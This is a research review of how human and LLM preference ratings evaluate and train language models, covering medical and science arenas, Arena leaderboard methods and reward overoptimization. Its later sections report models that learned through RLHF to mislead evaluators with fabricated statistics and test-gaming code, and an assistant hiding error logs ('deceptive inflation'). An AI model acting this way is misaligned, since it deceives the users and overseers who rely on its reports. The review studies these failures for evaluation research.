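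The sign is hard to interpret. If the calculation used Bradley-Terry scores, −0.61 means that preferred models failed less often, which would undermine the paper's conclusion. If it used rank numbers, where 1 is the most preferred, it means that they failed more often.

The paper's own table of results supports neither reading. These are its figures for 12 models:

| Model | Bradley-Terry score | Harmlessness failures | Accuracy failures | Tested on heart-trace images |
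|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.82 | 18.0% | 18.4% | No |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.73 | 7.2% | 5.1% | No |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 0.41 | 5.0% | 3.3% | No |
| GPT-5 | 0.33 | 14.5% | 12.3% | No |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.23 | 14.9% | 26.3% | Yes |
| Pixtral Large | 0.15 | 15.7% | 30.9% | Yes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.02 | 15.6% | 37.5% | Yes |
| MedGemma 27B | 0.01 | 9.2% | 6.3% | No |
| Qwen-VL Max | −0.08 | 17.7% | 42.0% | Yes |
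| Llama 3.3 70B Meditron | −0.25 | 14.8% | 0.0% | No |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −0.53 | 6.8% | 0.0% | No |
| GPT-4o | −0.70 | 15.7% | 35.4% | Yes |

In this table, how much clinicians liked a model is almost unrelated to how often they found it harmful. The correlation between Bradley-Terry scores and harmlessness failure rates is −0.06, and using ranks makes little difference. For accuracy failures, the correlation is −0.17.

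Twelve models are too few to rule out a relationship. The 95% interval around −0.06 runs from about −0.61 to 0.53, which is consistent with a fairly strong positive or negative relationship.

A bigger problem is that the models faced different tasks. Clinicians in different specialties chose the models they wanted to test, and only some models could read images. On electrocardiograms (ECGs), the heart traces in the last column, 89.9% of answers failed on accuracy or harmlessness, compared with 3.6% in reproductive health. All five models that clinicians tested on ECGs have accuracy failure rates above 26%, while the other seven have rates of 18.4% or lower. The two rates of 0.0% probably come from very few ratings, since the 95% interval for Llama 3.3's average accuracy extends to 2.32, above the scale's maximum of 2.

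A different mix of tasks can reverse the comparison. Suppose model A fails on 5% of text questions and 80% of ECGs, while model B fails on 10% and 90%. Model A is safer on both, but if 40% of its questions are ECGs and B gets none, A's overall failure rate is 35% and B's is 10%.

Votes are less exposed to this distortion because both models in a pair answer the same question. The correlation therefore compares preference scores that partly account for question difficulty with failure rates that don't. This could explain how clinicians can pick the safer answer in most pairs while the ranking shows no link to harm. Comparing the models' failures on identical questions would show whether it does. Elhassan and colleagues warn readers not to treat the table as a direct comparison of how dangerous the models are, but readers could easily take their headline example of 18.0% against 7.2% that way.

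The researchers also repeated the comparison separately for short and long answers. The correlation between clinicians' preferences and accuracy was 0.62 for short answers and 0.01 for long ones. This fits the earlier evidence that errors are harder to notice in longer answers, but it too depends on a handful of models. The failure rates in this part of the paper also don't match the table above. Harmlessness failures are reported as 22.6% for short answers and 49.7% for long ones, while no model in the table exceeds 18.0%.

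### The reasons clinicians give

*MedArena* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar platform where clinicians ask their own questions. By November 2025, 357 clinicians had cast 1,571 votes on 12 models. Voters could choose one answer, a tie or neither, and could add a reason.

Only 153 votes came with a reason. About a third of these mentioned depth and detail, and about a fifth mentioned accuracy or clinical validity. A clinician comparing two correct answers will naturally mention something other than accuracy, so these shares don't show that clinicians ranked detail above truth. The comments about accuracy show what expertise can add. One voter rejected both models' readings of a microscope image because one had invented a feature of the cells and the other had mistaken brain tissue for liver, which a member of the public could hardly have caught. Another noticed that a cited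 paper did not exist, which a member of the public could have checked.

Clinicians took a median of 55 seconds to vote, and an average of two and a half minutes. Bold text significantly helped an answer win, even after the researchers accounted for length and other formatting. Removing the estimated effect of style hardly changed the ranking, and the two versions had a correlation of 0.96. But nobody independently checked the answers, so this stability doesn't show that the ranking reflects accuracy. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that clinicians could prefer persuasive but wrong answers.

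Clinicians' rankings also depend on what they ask. On MedArena, GPT-4o ranked clearly above Gemini 2.0 Flash. On MOOVE, Gemini ranked higher by 0.93, enough to win 72% of votes. The versions of GPT-4o may have differed, and MOOVE included ECGs, where GPT-4o failed more often than any other model. A hospital that relied on either ranking could easily choose the wrong model for its own questions.

### Researchers who vote on scientific answers

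Outside medicine, the most favourable evidence comes from *SciArena* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a platform where researchers ask questions about scientific literature and two models answer from the same set of retrieved papers. It has collected 20,832 votes. The 102 researchers in the initial phase had each published at least two peer-reviewed papers and attended an hour of training.

Three of the paper's authors checked a random sample of 150 votes from the wider research community. They didn't know enough about the subject to judge 17 of them. Of the other 133, they called 98 (73.7%) clearly reasonable, 23 (17.3%) acceptable but debatable, and 12 (9.0%) wrong.

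With a sample this small, the true share of wrong votes could plausibly be from 5% to 15%. The authors counted a vote as wrong if most reviewers would probably disagree with it, so they were judging whether the preference made sense, not fact-checking the answers. Each author reviewed a separate set of 50 votes, and knowing how someone voted may have made that choice look more reasonable.

The researchers who judged responses for SciArena were much more consistent than the clinicians who did so for MOOVE. Two experts with similar backgrounds agreed on the same pair 82% of the time, and experts who judged a pair again after at least two weeks gave the same verdict 94% of the time. Training and close matching of experts to subjects may have helped. MOOVE's difficult patient cases probably leave more room for disagreement.

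How researchers respond to citations is better evidence that they look at the substance of an answer. Miroyan and colleagues found that visitors to Search Arena rewarded irrelevant links about as much as links that supported a claim. Zhao and colleagues ran a similar analysis of researchers' preferences, using a language model to judge the citations. Supporting citations raised an answer's chance of winning (a coefficient of 0.155), while irrelevant or contradicting ones lowered it by about the same amount (−0.154). In an otherwise even contest, a one-unit lead in supporting citations corresponds to a win rate of about 54%, and a one-unit lead in irrelevant or contradicting ones to about 46%.

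These effects are small but in the right direction. Length also mattered less than on the public sites, with a coefficient of 0.141 compared with 0.33 on Search Arena. Expertise may not fully explain these results, because SciArena also strips out bold text and bullet points, and its answers cite scientific papers, which its users often have a professional reason to read.

### Experts and the public

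None of these platforms shows the same answers to experts and non-experts. Xu, Song and colleagues (2023) came closer to this in *A Critical Evaluation of Evaluations for Long-form Question Answering*, which compares the reasons both groups gave for their choices. The researchers hired specialists in seven fields, including biology, law and history, to compare long answers and explain their preferences. Each question took 15 to 30 minutes. The researchers then read 50 of these explanations and 50 by crowdworkers from an earlier OpenAI project.

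Experts mentioned factual accuracy in 36 of the 50 explanations, and crowdworkers mentioned it in 20. Completeness decided the choice for experts 12 times and for crowdworkers 6 times. Crowdworkers cared more about whether an answer was concise and specific, which they could judge without knowing the subject. One biologist rejected an answer because it wrongly implied that blood thinners break up clots.

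Experts and the public both named ease of understanding more often than any other deciding factor. Experts therefore share some of the public's preference for readable answers, which is reasonable when the reader is a beginner.

The comparison has weaknesses. The two groups judged different questions, and the experts' explanations were about three times as long, which gave them more room to mention accuracy. Xu and colleagues also recorded which qualities raters mentioned, but not whether their judgments were correct. Experts in the same field often chose different answers, with kappas from 0.40 in economics to 0.65 in history. The researchers attribute this to experts weighing the same qualities differently.

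Wu and Aji gave both groups of raters the same answers, but the better-educated raters were not specialists, so the experiment can't measure how professional knowledge affects ratings.

Lay readers can find it very hard to recognise a doubtful medical answer. Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024), in *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, took questions from HealthTap, a website where doctors answer patients, and had GPT-3 answer them too. Four physicians rated the accuracy of GPT-3's answers. The researchers then showed 96 members of the public a mixture of answers without saying who had written them:

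| Answer | Called it valid | Trust (out of 5) | Would follow the advice (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, high accuracy | 95% | 4.26 | 4.00 |
| GPT-3, low accuracy | 87% | 4.06 | 3.85 |
| Doctor | 81% | 3.85 | 3.68 |

Participants rated GPT-3's more accurate answers slightly higher than its less accurate ones, but they judged 87% of the less accurate ones valid. They trusted the less accurate answers about as much as the doctors' answers.

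The "low accuracy" group included answers that weren't plainly wrong, such as any whose accuracy three physicians rated "maybe" and the fourth rated "yes". Participants also said they understood the doctors' answers less well, and some of those answers were hurried notes with typing errors. People asking about their own health might be more careful than participants imagining themselves as patients.

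Physicians have biases too. In a smaller part of the study, six physicians who didn't know who had written the answers rated the doctors' and GPT-3's answers about equally. Three others, who did know, gave GPT-3 significantly lower ratings for accuracy and completeness. Because the two groups were made up of different physicians, knowing the source may not fully explain the gap. But it is a good reason to hide the source from expert raters, as MOOVE and MedArena both do.

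## What do public preference leaderboards measure?

Public preference leaderboards measure how often a model's answers win votes from people who choose their own questions and don't have to check the answers. More accurate answers win somewhat more often, but so do longer and better-formatted ones. Operators can correct for length and formatting, but the corrected scores don't show whether the answers were true.

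The best-known leaderboard, Arena, began in 2023 as Chatbot Arena, a research project at the University of California, Berkeley. It later became LMArena, then took its present name in January 2026. Its voters tend to favour the more harmful of two answers and, on moral questions, the more agreeable one.

### How a vote becomes a score

According to Arena's *FAQ*, the site reveals the two models' names straight after each vote, and the ranking includes only votes cast before the names appear. Anyone can vote as often as they like, and voters don't have to look anything up.

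The operators then discard some votes. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* describes filters for prompts that many people repeat, questions meant to make a model reveal its name, and users whose votes look arbitrary. These filters don't remove the vote of someone who reads both replies carefully and chooses a well-written falsehood. The remaining votes go into a Bradley-Terry model, which produces scores on an Elo-like scale. A 100-point lead over another model means the higher-scoring model should win about 64% of votes between the two.

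Since November 2025, Arena has also published a separate "Expert" ranking, based on the 5.5% of prompts that require the most specialised reasoning, and rankings for fields such as medicine and law. Arena chooses the votes for these rankings by the prompt, not by the voter's expertise, so a medical vote may come from a doctor or a patient. But only clinicians vote on MOOVE and MedArena.

Votes can also reflect factors unrelated to the quality of either answer. In March 2026, the operators started turning a tenth of ordinary one-model chats into comparisons. People in these chats favoured the answer on the left, and they also favoured models from the same company as the one they had just been talking to. The operators added a term for each bias to the Bradley-Terry formula to stop these biases from raising or lowering the models' scores. They had already used the same technique to correct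 for style.

### Holding style equal

In August 2024, some people wondered why GPT-4o-mini, one of OpenAI's smaller models, ranked so high on Chatbot Arena and Anthropic's Claude models so low. In *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang introduced "style control" to find out how much length and formatting affected these rankings.

For each vote, they compared the two answers on four features: length, headings, bold text and lists. They measured length in tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write, and calculated the difference like this:

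$$z_{\text{length}} = \frac{\text{length}_A - \text{length}_B}{\text{length}_A + \text{length}_B}$$

Dividing the difference in token counts by their total makes it proportional. An extra 20 tokens gives 0.02 if the answers have 520 and 500 tokens, but 0.33 if they have 40 and 20.

After putting the four differences on a common scale, they added them to the Bradley-Terry formula:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + \exp\big(-(s_A - s_B + \gamma_1 z_1 + \gamma_2 z_2 + \gamma_3 z_3 + \gamma_4 z_4)\big)}$$

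Each *γ* is the weight of one style feature, fitted to the votes together with the model scores. The fit can separate the weights from the scores because a model's answers are longer on some prompts than on others. If models win more often when their answers are longer than their rivals', length gets a positive weight. The style-controlled ranking uses only the scores *s*. These predict which model would win if both answers had the same length and formatting.

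LMArena's later analysis, *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, found a weight of 0.24 for length and only 0.03 for headings. Suppose model A wins 60% of its votes against model B, a Bradley-Terry gap of 0.41, and its answers are usually longer by one unit on the common scale. Subtracting 0.24 for length leaves a gap of 0.17, so A would win about 54% of votes if the answers were equally long.

Style control moved GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini below most of the leading models in the 2024 ranking and raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B. On hard prompts, it moved Claude 3.5 Sonnet into a tie for first place.

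### Why style control can't detect errors

Style control changes how the votes are interpreted but adds no new evidence about the answers. For example, two chilli recipes might have the same length and layout, but one leaves out boiling the beans. Every style difference is then zero, so the formula reduces to the ordinary Bradley-Terry formula. If voters don't know that boiling destroys a toxin in the beans, they will split their votes about evenly between the dangerous recipe and the safe one.

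In *Nonparametric LLM Evaluation from Preference Data*, Frauen, Deviyani and colleagues (2026) developed a ranking method that avoids some of the Bradley-Terry model's assumptions and gives valid margins of error with more complex models, but its scores are still only relative.

The corrected scores still include the effects of any features the operators didn't measure. When LMArena controlled for emotional tone and emoji as well as length and formatting, Grok-3 and an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick fell in the ranking, while Claude 3.7 rose. Some models had probably been scoring higher because of a cheerful tone rather than better content, though Arena cautions that answers with a positive tone may also be better.

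The same problem affects length, so style control can remove real merit. If a recipe beats a shorter one because it explains how to make the beans safe, the regression may credit part of that win to its length. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang acknowledge this and give the example of step-by-step reasoning, which can make an answer both longer and better. The weight for length is also an average across all models, so it will tend to deduct too much from models whose long answers are informative and too little from models that pad.

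The right correction also depends on the task. In August 2025, the operators made ordinary Bradley-Terry scores the default again on their search leaderboard, because style affected votes differently in search.

Arena votes may still contain some information about accuracy. Findeis and colleagues found that being "more factually correct" had a strength of 0.11 in their arena data, behind structured formatting (0.17) and length (0.16) but ahead of the other traits they tested. However, a language model judged which answer was more correct, and detail may have biased its judgments. If voters' preference for length is mostly unrelated to accuracy, style control should make the accuracy signal easier to see. To check this, researchers could fact-check a sample of answers from each model and see whether the ordinary or the style-controlled ranking fits the results better.

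### Two versions of Llama 4

In April 2025, Meta released Llama 4 Maverick and promoted its high rank on LMArena. The model that had earned this rank was an "experimental chat version", not the one that people could download. The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) followed what happened to the ranks:

| Version and ranking | Place |
|---|---|
| Experimental version, ordinary ranking | 2nd |
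| Experimental version with style control | 5th |
| Standard version, a few days later | 32nd |

LMArena published more than 2,000 comparisons between the experimental version and rival models. The experimental version's answers were consistently longer and more heavily formatted than its rivals', and often included emoji. LMArena wrote that Meta should have made clear that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (statement reproduced in Willison, 2025). It also promised to tighten its policy.

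Meta's head of generative AI, Ahmad Al-Dahle, denied that the company had trained its models on test questions and attributed reports of uneven quality to early technical problems. The Decoder reported that Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, later told the *Financial Times* that the results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks.

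The episode shows that a developer can produce two versions of a model with very different appeal to voters. It doesn't show which version was more accurate, because the ranks come from votes, not fact checks. Style control moved the experimental version down only three places, so length and formatting probably explain only part of the gap. The experimental version's tone may explain more, or that version may have been better in ways that voters were right to value.

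Rankings can also exaggerate differences, since many models had almost the same score. Llama 4 Maverick ranked 15th of 101 models on an index of standard benchmarks at its release, according to *Llama 4 Maverick* by Epoch AI, a research group. That rank and its 32nd place on LMArena are both well below second, but they are not directly comparable because Epoch AI tracks a different set of models.

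### Choosing the winner from many private tests

Developers can also test several versions privately on the arena before deciding which to release, and make only the best score public. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) identified 27 private models from Meta before the release of Llama 4, and another 16 on the leaderboard for images. Google had 10 on the main site between January and March 2025, while academic labs had none.

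This practice raises the published score even if all the versions are equally good, because one of them will be luckier than the rest. If the scores follow a bell curve, the best of *N* versions will on average score

$$\text{average} + c_N \times \text{standard deviation}$$

where *c* is about 1.5 for 10 versions, 1.9 for 20 and 2.2 for 50. The gain therefore depends heavily on how much the versions' scores vary.

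Singh and colleagues simulated the process with an assumed amount of variation. They report a gain of about 50 points from 20 versions in one place and about 100 points from 10 versions in another. By the formula above, these results imply standard deviations of roughly 27 and 65 points, so they can't both come from the same assumption. Arena objected that the researchers had chosen the variation arbitrarily, and put the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes.

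Arena's estimate is plausible if luck is the only difference between the versions. With 3,000 votes against equally strong opponents, a score has a standard error of about 6 points, so the luckiest of 50 identical models would score about 14 points too high. Arena also pointed out that this advantage disappears as new votes come in.

Singh and colleagues also ran a small live test, submitting the same model, Aya-Vision-8B, twice under different names. One copy scored 1,069 and the other 1,052, with four other models ranked between them. Arena replied that the margins of error overlapped, so the difference was statistical noise. That is true, but a company benefits from this noise if it can publish the higher score and withhold the lower one.

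They also submitted two versions of a larger model, Aya-Vision-32B, each slightly better than the other on different benchmarks. These scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models in between. The margins of error overlap here too, but some of the 38-point gap may be a real difference in how much voters liked the answers, which new votes would not remove.

The researchers disclose that several of them worked at Cohere, which makes the Aya models and competes on the leaderboard. They recommended that Arena publish every private score and limit each company to about three versions at a time. Arena responded that helping companies find their best model is "a good thing", and that any company may test as many versions as the site has room for. But "best" here means best at winning votes, so a company that chooses among 27 versions this way will pick the most accurate one only if voters also like it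 most.

The rules have changed since then, but companies may still test several versions of a model, see the results privately and withdraw the ones they don't want. Since September 2025, a model tested anonymously before release carries a "preliminary" label until it has collected enough new votes, which addresses scores inflated by luck. Arena's current policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, also requires companies that want a score before a model's public release to confirm in writing that they will release the same model, which directly addresses the Llama 4 problem.

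### When a language model casts the votes

Human votes take time to collect, so many developers use Arena-Hard-Auto, an automatic substitute with 500 questions. An LLM judge compares each answer with one from an older version of GPT-4. *Style Outweighs Substance* (Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues, 2024) tested whether models that score higher with such judges are also more knowledgeable or safer. No people rated answers in the experiments, so the results are about LLM judges.

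Four LLM judges first gave an overall preference and separate preferences on five criteria. Across models, the overall scores correlated at 0.999 with style, 0.88 with correctness and 0.73 with safety. As with the clinicians' scores on MOOVE, an overall impression may have influenced all of these ratings.

Changing the answers is a better test. The researchers took one model's answers and altered an important fact in each by hand, for example by turning "always" into "never". In other copies, they had GPT-4o-mini change the style while keeping the facts. The judge's score for the model then fell by these amounts:

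| Change | Fall in score |
|---|---|
| Blander, more repetitive wording | 8% |
| One important fact made wrong | 13% |
| Much shorter | 63% |
| Sarcastic tone | 96% |

The changes aren't equally large, since sarcasm affects a whole answer while the error affects only one claim. The judge may also have missed many of the errors, as human raters often do. Still, a developer relying on this score would learn far more about a model's tone than about its mistakes.

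Feuer and colleagues also built SOS-Bench, which combines 19 existing test sets with known correct answers, 152,380 items in all. It measures world knowledge, instruction following and safety. They used it to compare three small models before and after training on preference data with a method called direct preference optimisation:

| Model | LLM judge's score | World knowledge | Instruction following | Safety |
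|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu | 4.3 → 12.4 | 25.5 → 24.5 | 43.8 → 44.5 | 50.6 → 51.0 |
| Magpie | 18.0 → 40.8 | 23.6 → 21.8 | 36.6 → 38.5 | 43.9 → 48.9 |
| UltraChat | 9.2 → 13.8 | 23.2 → 21.4 | 41.4 → 39.4 | 47.9 → 48.5 |

For all three models, the judge's score rose while world knowledge fell. Magpie's judge score more than doubled, while its knowledge score dropped by 1.8 points. The researchers conclude that LLM judges' preferences "do not correlate" with concrete measures of safety, knowledge and instruction following. For safety, that claim is stronger than this table supports, since all three models improved on safety and Magpie gained the most on both safety and judge score.

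In a related experiment in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh and colleagues trained models on different mixtures of data. They found that raising the share of arena data from zero to 70% increased the win rate on Arena-Hard from 23.5% to 49.9%, but the models improved little on other tasks. Arena objected that this test uses an LLM judge instead of human votes, so the result can't show how much the training would raise a model's score on the arena itself.

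### How well arena scores agree with other tests

Arenas have advantages over tests with an answer key. Visitors keep bringing new questions, so a developer can't raise a model's score just by training it on a fixed list of answers. Their requests also resemble ordinary use more than multiple-choice questions do, and the person who asked knows best whether a reply answered what they meant. Even Singh and colleagues, among the arena's strongest critics, write that it filled a critical gap when academic tests no longer reflected how people used chatbots.

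Arena scores also agree with other tests to some extent. Feuer and colleagues compared the scores of eight leading models on Chatbot Arena and Arena-Hard with two collections of questions that have known answers, HELM and LiveBench. These are the correlations:

| | HELM | LiveBench |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena (human votes) | 0.68 | 0.65 |
| Arena-Hard (LLM judge) | 0.40 | 0.51 |

Human votes agreed better with both HELM and LiveBench than the LLM judge did. This favours the arena, though readers could easily miss it if they go by the paper's title, *Style Outweighs Substance*. But the comparison covers only eight models, and the 95% interval around the 0.68 correlation runs from about −0.05 to 0.94, so the true relationship could be anything from none to very strong. Even a high correlation would not mean that voters notice false claims, because both tests also cover skills such as reasoning,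 and a more capable model may write better answers and also make fewer mistakes.

The comparison dates from 2024, and the gaps between leading models have changed since. Arena now publishes results that could support a better comparison. In March 2026, it described BullshitBench, which gives models questions based on nonsensical premises and measures how often they object. Across more than 80 models, the rate of clear objections ranged from 2% to 91%. In October 2026, Arena added an Alignment Index, which measures failures such as unauthorised actions and false claims to have finished a task. Correlating either measure with the same models' vote-based scores would show how far visitors' preferences reflect these failures.

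## What happens when models are trained to win preference ratings?

Training a model to win preference ratings usually improves its answers at first. If training goes on long enough, the predicted ratings can keep rising while the answers get worse. Such training can also make a model more accurate and much safer, provided the ratings reflect accuracy and harm.

### How training magnifies a small bias

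Think of a reward model's score for an answer as the sum of two parts:

$$\hat r = q + b$$

Here *q* is the answer's true quality, and the bias *b* is everything else that affects the score, such as a confident tone or a mistake that raters tend to miss.

Suppose a model answers the chilli question in three ways (the numbers are invented):

| Kind of answer | How often the model writes it | Quality | Bias | Score |
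|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary recipe | 89% | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Good recipe that says to boil the beans | 10% | 8 | 0 | 8 |
| Polished recipe that skips the boiling | 1% | 2 | 7 | 9 |

This reward model looks excellent on ordinary measures. Given two random answers, it ranks the worse one higher only about 2% of the time, and these errors occur when exactly one of the answers is the polished recipe.

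Now let the model write *n* answers and keep the one with the highest score, a method called best-of-*n* sampling:

| Answers to choose from | Polished recipe wins | Average bias | Average quality | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.1 | 5.3 | 5.3 |
| 10 | 10% | 0.7 | 6.5 | 7.2 |
| 100 | 63% | 4.4 | 4.2 | 8.6 |
| 1,000 | 100% | 7.0 | 2.0 | 9.0 |

Choosing from 10 answers helps because it mostly finds good recipes, but choosing from 1,000 almost always finds a dangerous one. Someone looking only at the last column would see steady progress. Reinforcement learning has a similar effect, but it works by making high-scoring answers more likely, so an answer that the model once wrote 1% of the time can become its usual one.

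Some biases are much less harmful. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, work out what happens if the bias is random noise that follows a bell curve and has nothing to do with quality. With both averages set to zero, the expected quality of an answer with a given score is

$$E[q \mid \hat r] = \hat r \times \frac{\text{Var}(q)}{\text{Var}(q) + \text{Var}(b)}$$

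If the variance of the bias is a quarter of the variance of quality, 80% of every gain in score is a real gain in quality, no matter how hard the model searches for high-scoring answers. This kind of bias makes the search less effective but never makes the answers worse. Quality falls only if the highest-scoring answers are ones that the reward model badly overrates, like the polished recipe.

### The peak and the decline

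Gao and colleagues measured the decline, which they call overoptimisation. Asking people to judge every stage of training would have cost too much, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human raters. They had it label 100,000 pairs of answers and trained smaller reward models on 90,000 of those labels. They then optimised a language model to score well on the smaller models and scored its answers with the gold model.

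The gold score rose and then fell, while the smaller models' own scores kept climbing. For best-of-*n* sampling, the gold score followed a simple curve:

$$R(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d)$$

The distance *d* is the square root of the KL divergence, a measure of how far the optimised model's answers have moved from the original model's. The constants *α* and *β* depend on the reward model. The gain peaks at a distance of *α*/2*β* and returns to zero at twice that distance. The researchers fitted this curve to runs with up to 1,000 answers per prompt, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. Reinforcement learning gave a similar rise and fall, with log *d* in place of the second *d*.

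Larger reward models and more comparisons both raised the peak gold score. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models did little better than guessing. A penalty for drifting from the original model, like the one in InstructGPT's training, worked much like stopping early. It limited the fall in the gold score but didn't improve the score at any given distance from the original model. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their settings.

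The pattern also appears in training methods that have no separate reward model. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found that the curve that fits reinforcement learning also fits these methods' win rates, as judged by GPT-4. Correcting for length during training did not prevent the decline and may have made it worse. In his course slides, Lambert describes the same shape as typical of RLHF. He says the training reward keeps climbing while other evaluations peak and then drop, and the answers become wordy and sound confident without helping more.

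Collecting more votes helps, but slowly. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) trained small reward models on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons judged by a 70-billion-parameter reward model, then picked the best of up to 8,192 answers per prompt. The highest gain they could reach grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. In the simplest form of their theory, going from a thousand votes to a million raises the attainable gain by about 41%. A plain logarithm fitted the data about as well for their smallest reward model, so the exact formula is less certain than the slow growth. The theory also implies that developers with few votes should stop optimising sooner.

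Neither the Gao nor the Aouad experiments used human raters. Both measured how far a reward model strays from the judge it learned from, and more votes narrow that gap. If the judge has a bias, more votes also make the reward model copy that bias more closely. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their setup leaves out a second gap, between what raters choose and what people really want.

### Training that made wrong answers more convincing

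Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) studied that second gap in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, using human evaluators and tasks with known answers.

In the reading task, a 7-billion-parameter model read a long passage and a question with two possible answers, then chose one answer and argued for it. In the programming task, another model of the same size wrote Python programs. A program counted as correct only if it passed all of the benchmark's tests for it, 34 on average.

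The researchers trained the reading model separately with two reward models, one trained on people's verdicts on answers and arguments from an earlier experiment and the other on Chatbot Arena votes. They had too few human ratings of programs to train a reward model, so they rewarded the programming model for passing the two simplest tests. This imitated evaluators in a pilot study, who had typically written two or three simple tests. The reward correlated with evaluators' verdicts (0.59) almost as strongly as those verdicts correlated with each other (0.63).

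Then 35 people, mostly teachers, writers, editors and college students, judged the reading answers. They could see the passage, but it was about 5,000 tokens long, far more than most people can read in the three minutes they had. Ten students with Python experience judged the programs. They had ten minutes per program and could run their own tests. None of the judges knew whether an answer came from before or after the training, and they were paid more for correct verdicts.

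| | Reading, reward from people's verdicts | Reading, reward from arena votes | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in approval, in points | +6.0 | +9.4 | +14.3 |
| Evaluators' verdicts that were wrong | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Wrong answers that evaluators accepted | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three. Approval rose because the evaluators accepted more wrong answers. In the first column, their verdicts on the model's answers after training were wrong more than half the time. The last row covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so a change in which questions it answered correctly can't explain the rise.

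The evaluators spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs than on the original model's (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests, so they had not put in less effort.

Training changed the models' wrong answers. Before training, the reading model's answers often contradicted themselves or cited irrelevant evidence. After training, its arguments were consistent and included made-up statistics and quotations that sounded right. The trained programming model wrote code that was hard to follow but passed simple tests. On one problem, its program passed all three of an evaluator's tests but only 32.6% of the benchmark's. The original model's program passed 58.1% of the benchmark's tests, but its layout was so clear that the evaluator found the mistake by reading it.

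Wen and colleagues also ran a comparison in which they rewarded the models only for being correct. Correctness rose this time, while approval rose only slightly or fell. The share of wrong answers that evaluators accepted grew much less than in the main runs. Evaluators often marked the reading answers "unsure" because this training had not made the arguments persuasive. This run used 160 of the original 250 questions. It suggests that the flawed rewards caused the harm, since the same kind of training did far less damage when the reward was correct.

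### The dispute over the missing stories

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll report that they set out to build on this study and found serious problems in its code. The training program cut the reading passages so short that, by GPT-4o's estimate, 86–88% of them no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward models weren't given the passages at all. So the reading model usually couldn't work out the right answer, and its reward couldn't depend on whether the answer fitted the story, which left it little to learn except how to sound plausible.

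The researchers repeated the run based on arena votes, this time giving full passages to both the language model and the reward model, which required a newer language model with room for longer texts. They also had the language model reason before answering and told the reward model to judge whether the answer was correct. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original study it had stayed at about 50%. When they cut the passages again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed near chance, though it no longer fell as the reward rose.

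Chandna and colleagues tested only one of the three setups and didn't repeat the human evaluation, so they didn't show whether their better-trained model would have misled people. Their criticism also applies less to the programming result, since the program cut only about a third of the problem descriptions. Wen and colleagues replied that they had deliberately limited the reward model's information because real raters don't have time to check long documents.

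That reply is reasonable for raters who check nothing, but the original paper didn't mention the missing passages and presented its training as standard. The study is still good evidence that a model can become better at fooling people when its reward doesn't depend on correctness, but weak evidence of how often this happens in ordinary RLHF, where the reward model usually gets the same text as the language model. The rerun is one of the better results for preference training, because a reward model trained on arena votes improved a model's accuracy once the reward model was given the evidence.

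### When raters see only part of what happened

Raters often judge work they can't fully see, especially when it is done by AI agents, which run commands and edit files and then report back. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang et al., 2024) analyses this situation mathematically.

Their central point follows from one line of accounting. The reward that raters perceive equals the true reward plus their overestimates, minus their underestimates:

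$$J_{\text{perceived}} = J_{\text{true}} + E_{\text{over}} - E_{\text{under}}$$

Suppose training finds the behaviour with the highest perceived reward, but its true reward is lower than that of the best available behaviour. Because its perceived reward is at least as high as the best behaviour's, raters must overestimate it more than the best behaviour, underestimate it less, or both.

Lang and colleagues call the first failure deceptive inflation, in which the model makes its work look better than it is. One of their examples is an assistant that installs software and can hide error messages from the log that the user reads. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a visible error is worth −5, a hidden error −6 because it is harder to fix, and not trying 0. After a hidden error the log is empty, as it would be if the assistant had never tried. A user who thinks there is a 20% chance of a hidden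 error will value the empty log at 0.2 × (−6) = −1.2. That is better than −5, so training favours hiding the error, even without any intention to deceive.

In the second failure, overjustification, the model gives up too much of what the user wants in order to show that its work is good. The assistant might fill the log with pages of detail that the user doesn't want, because the evidence of good work raises the rating more than the clutter lowers it. A chatbot that attaches six citations to a simple answer may be doing something similar.

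The result rests on strong assumptions. It assumes that raters choose according to the average reward of everything they think might have happened, and that they consider only events that could have produced what they saw. It also assumes that the reward model reads the complete record, including the parts hidden from the raters, and that training finds the best possible behaviour. The outcome also depends on how suspicious the raters are. A rater who put the chance of a hidden error at 90% would value the empty log at −5.4, and training would no longer favour hiding errors.

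These assumptions suggest some remedies. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) traces the two failures to the mismatch between what the rater sees and what the reward model receives. When the model understands the evidence visible to the rater no better than the rater does, the paper proposes training the reward model on that evidence alone. *RLHS* (2025) proposes collecting ratings after raters have seen an answer's simulated consequences. For example, someone who rated the chilli recipe after a simulated dinner would be much more likely to notice the beans.

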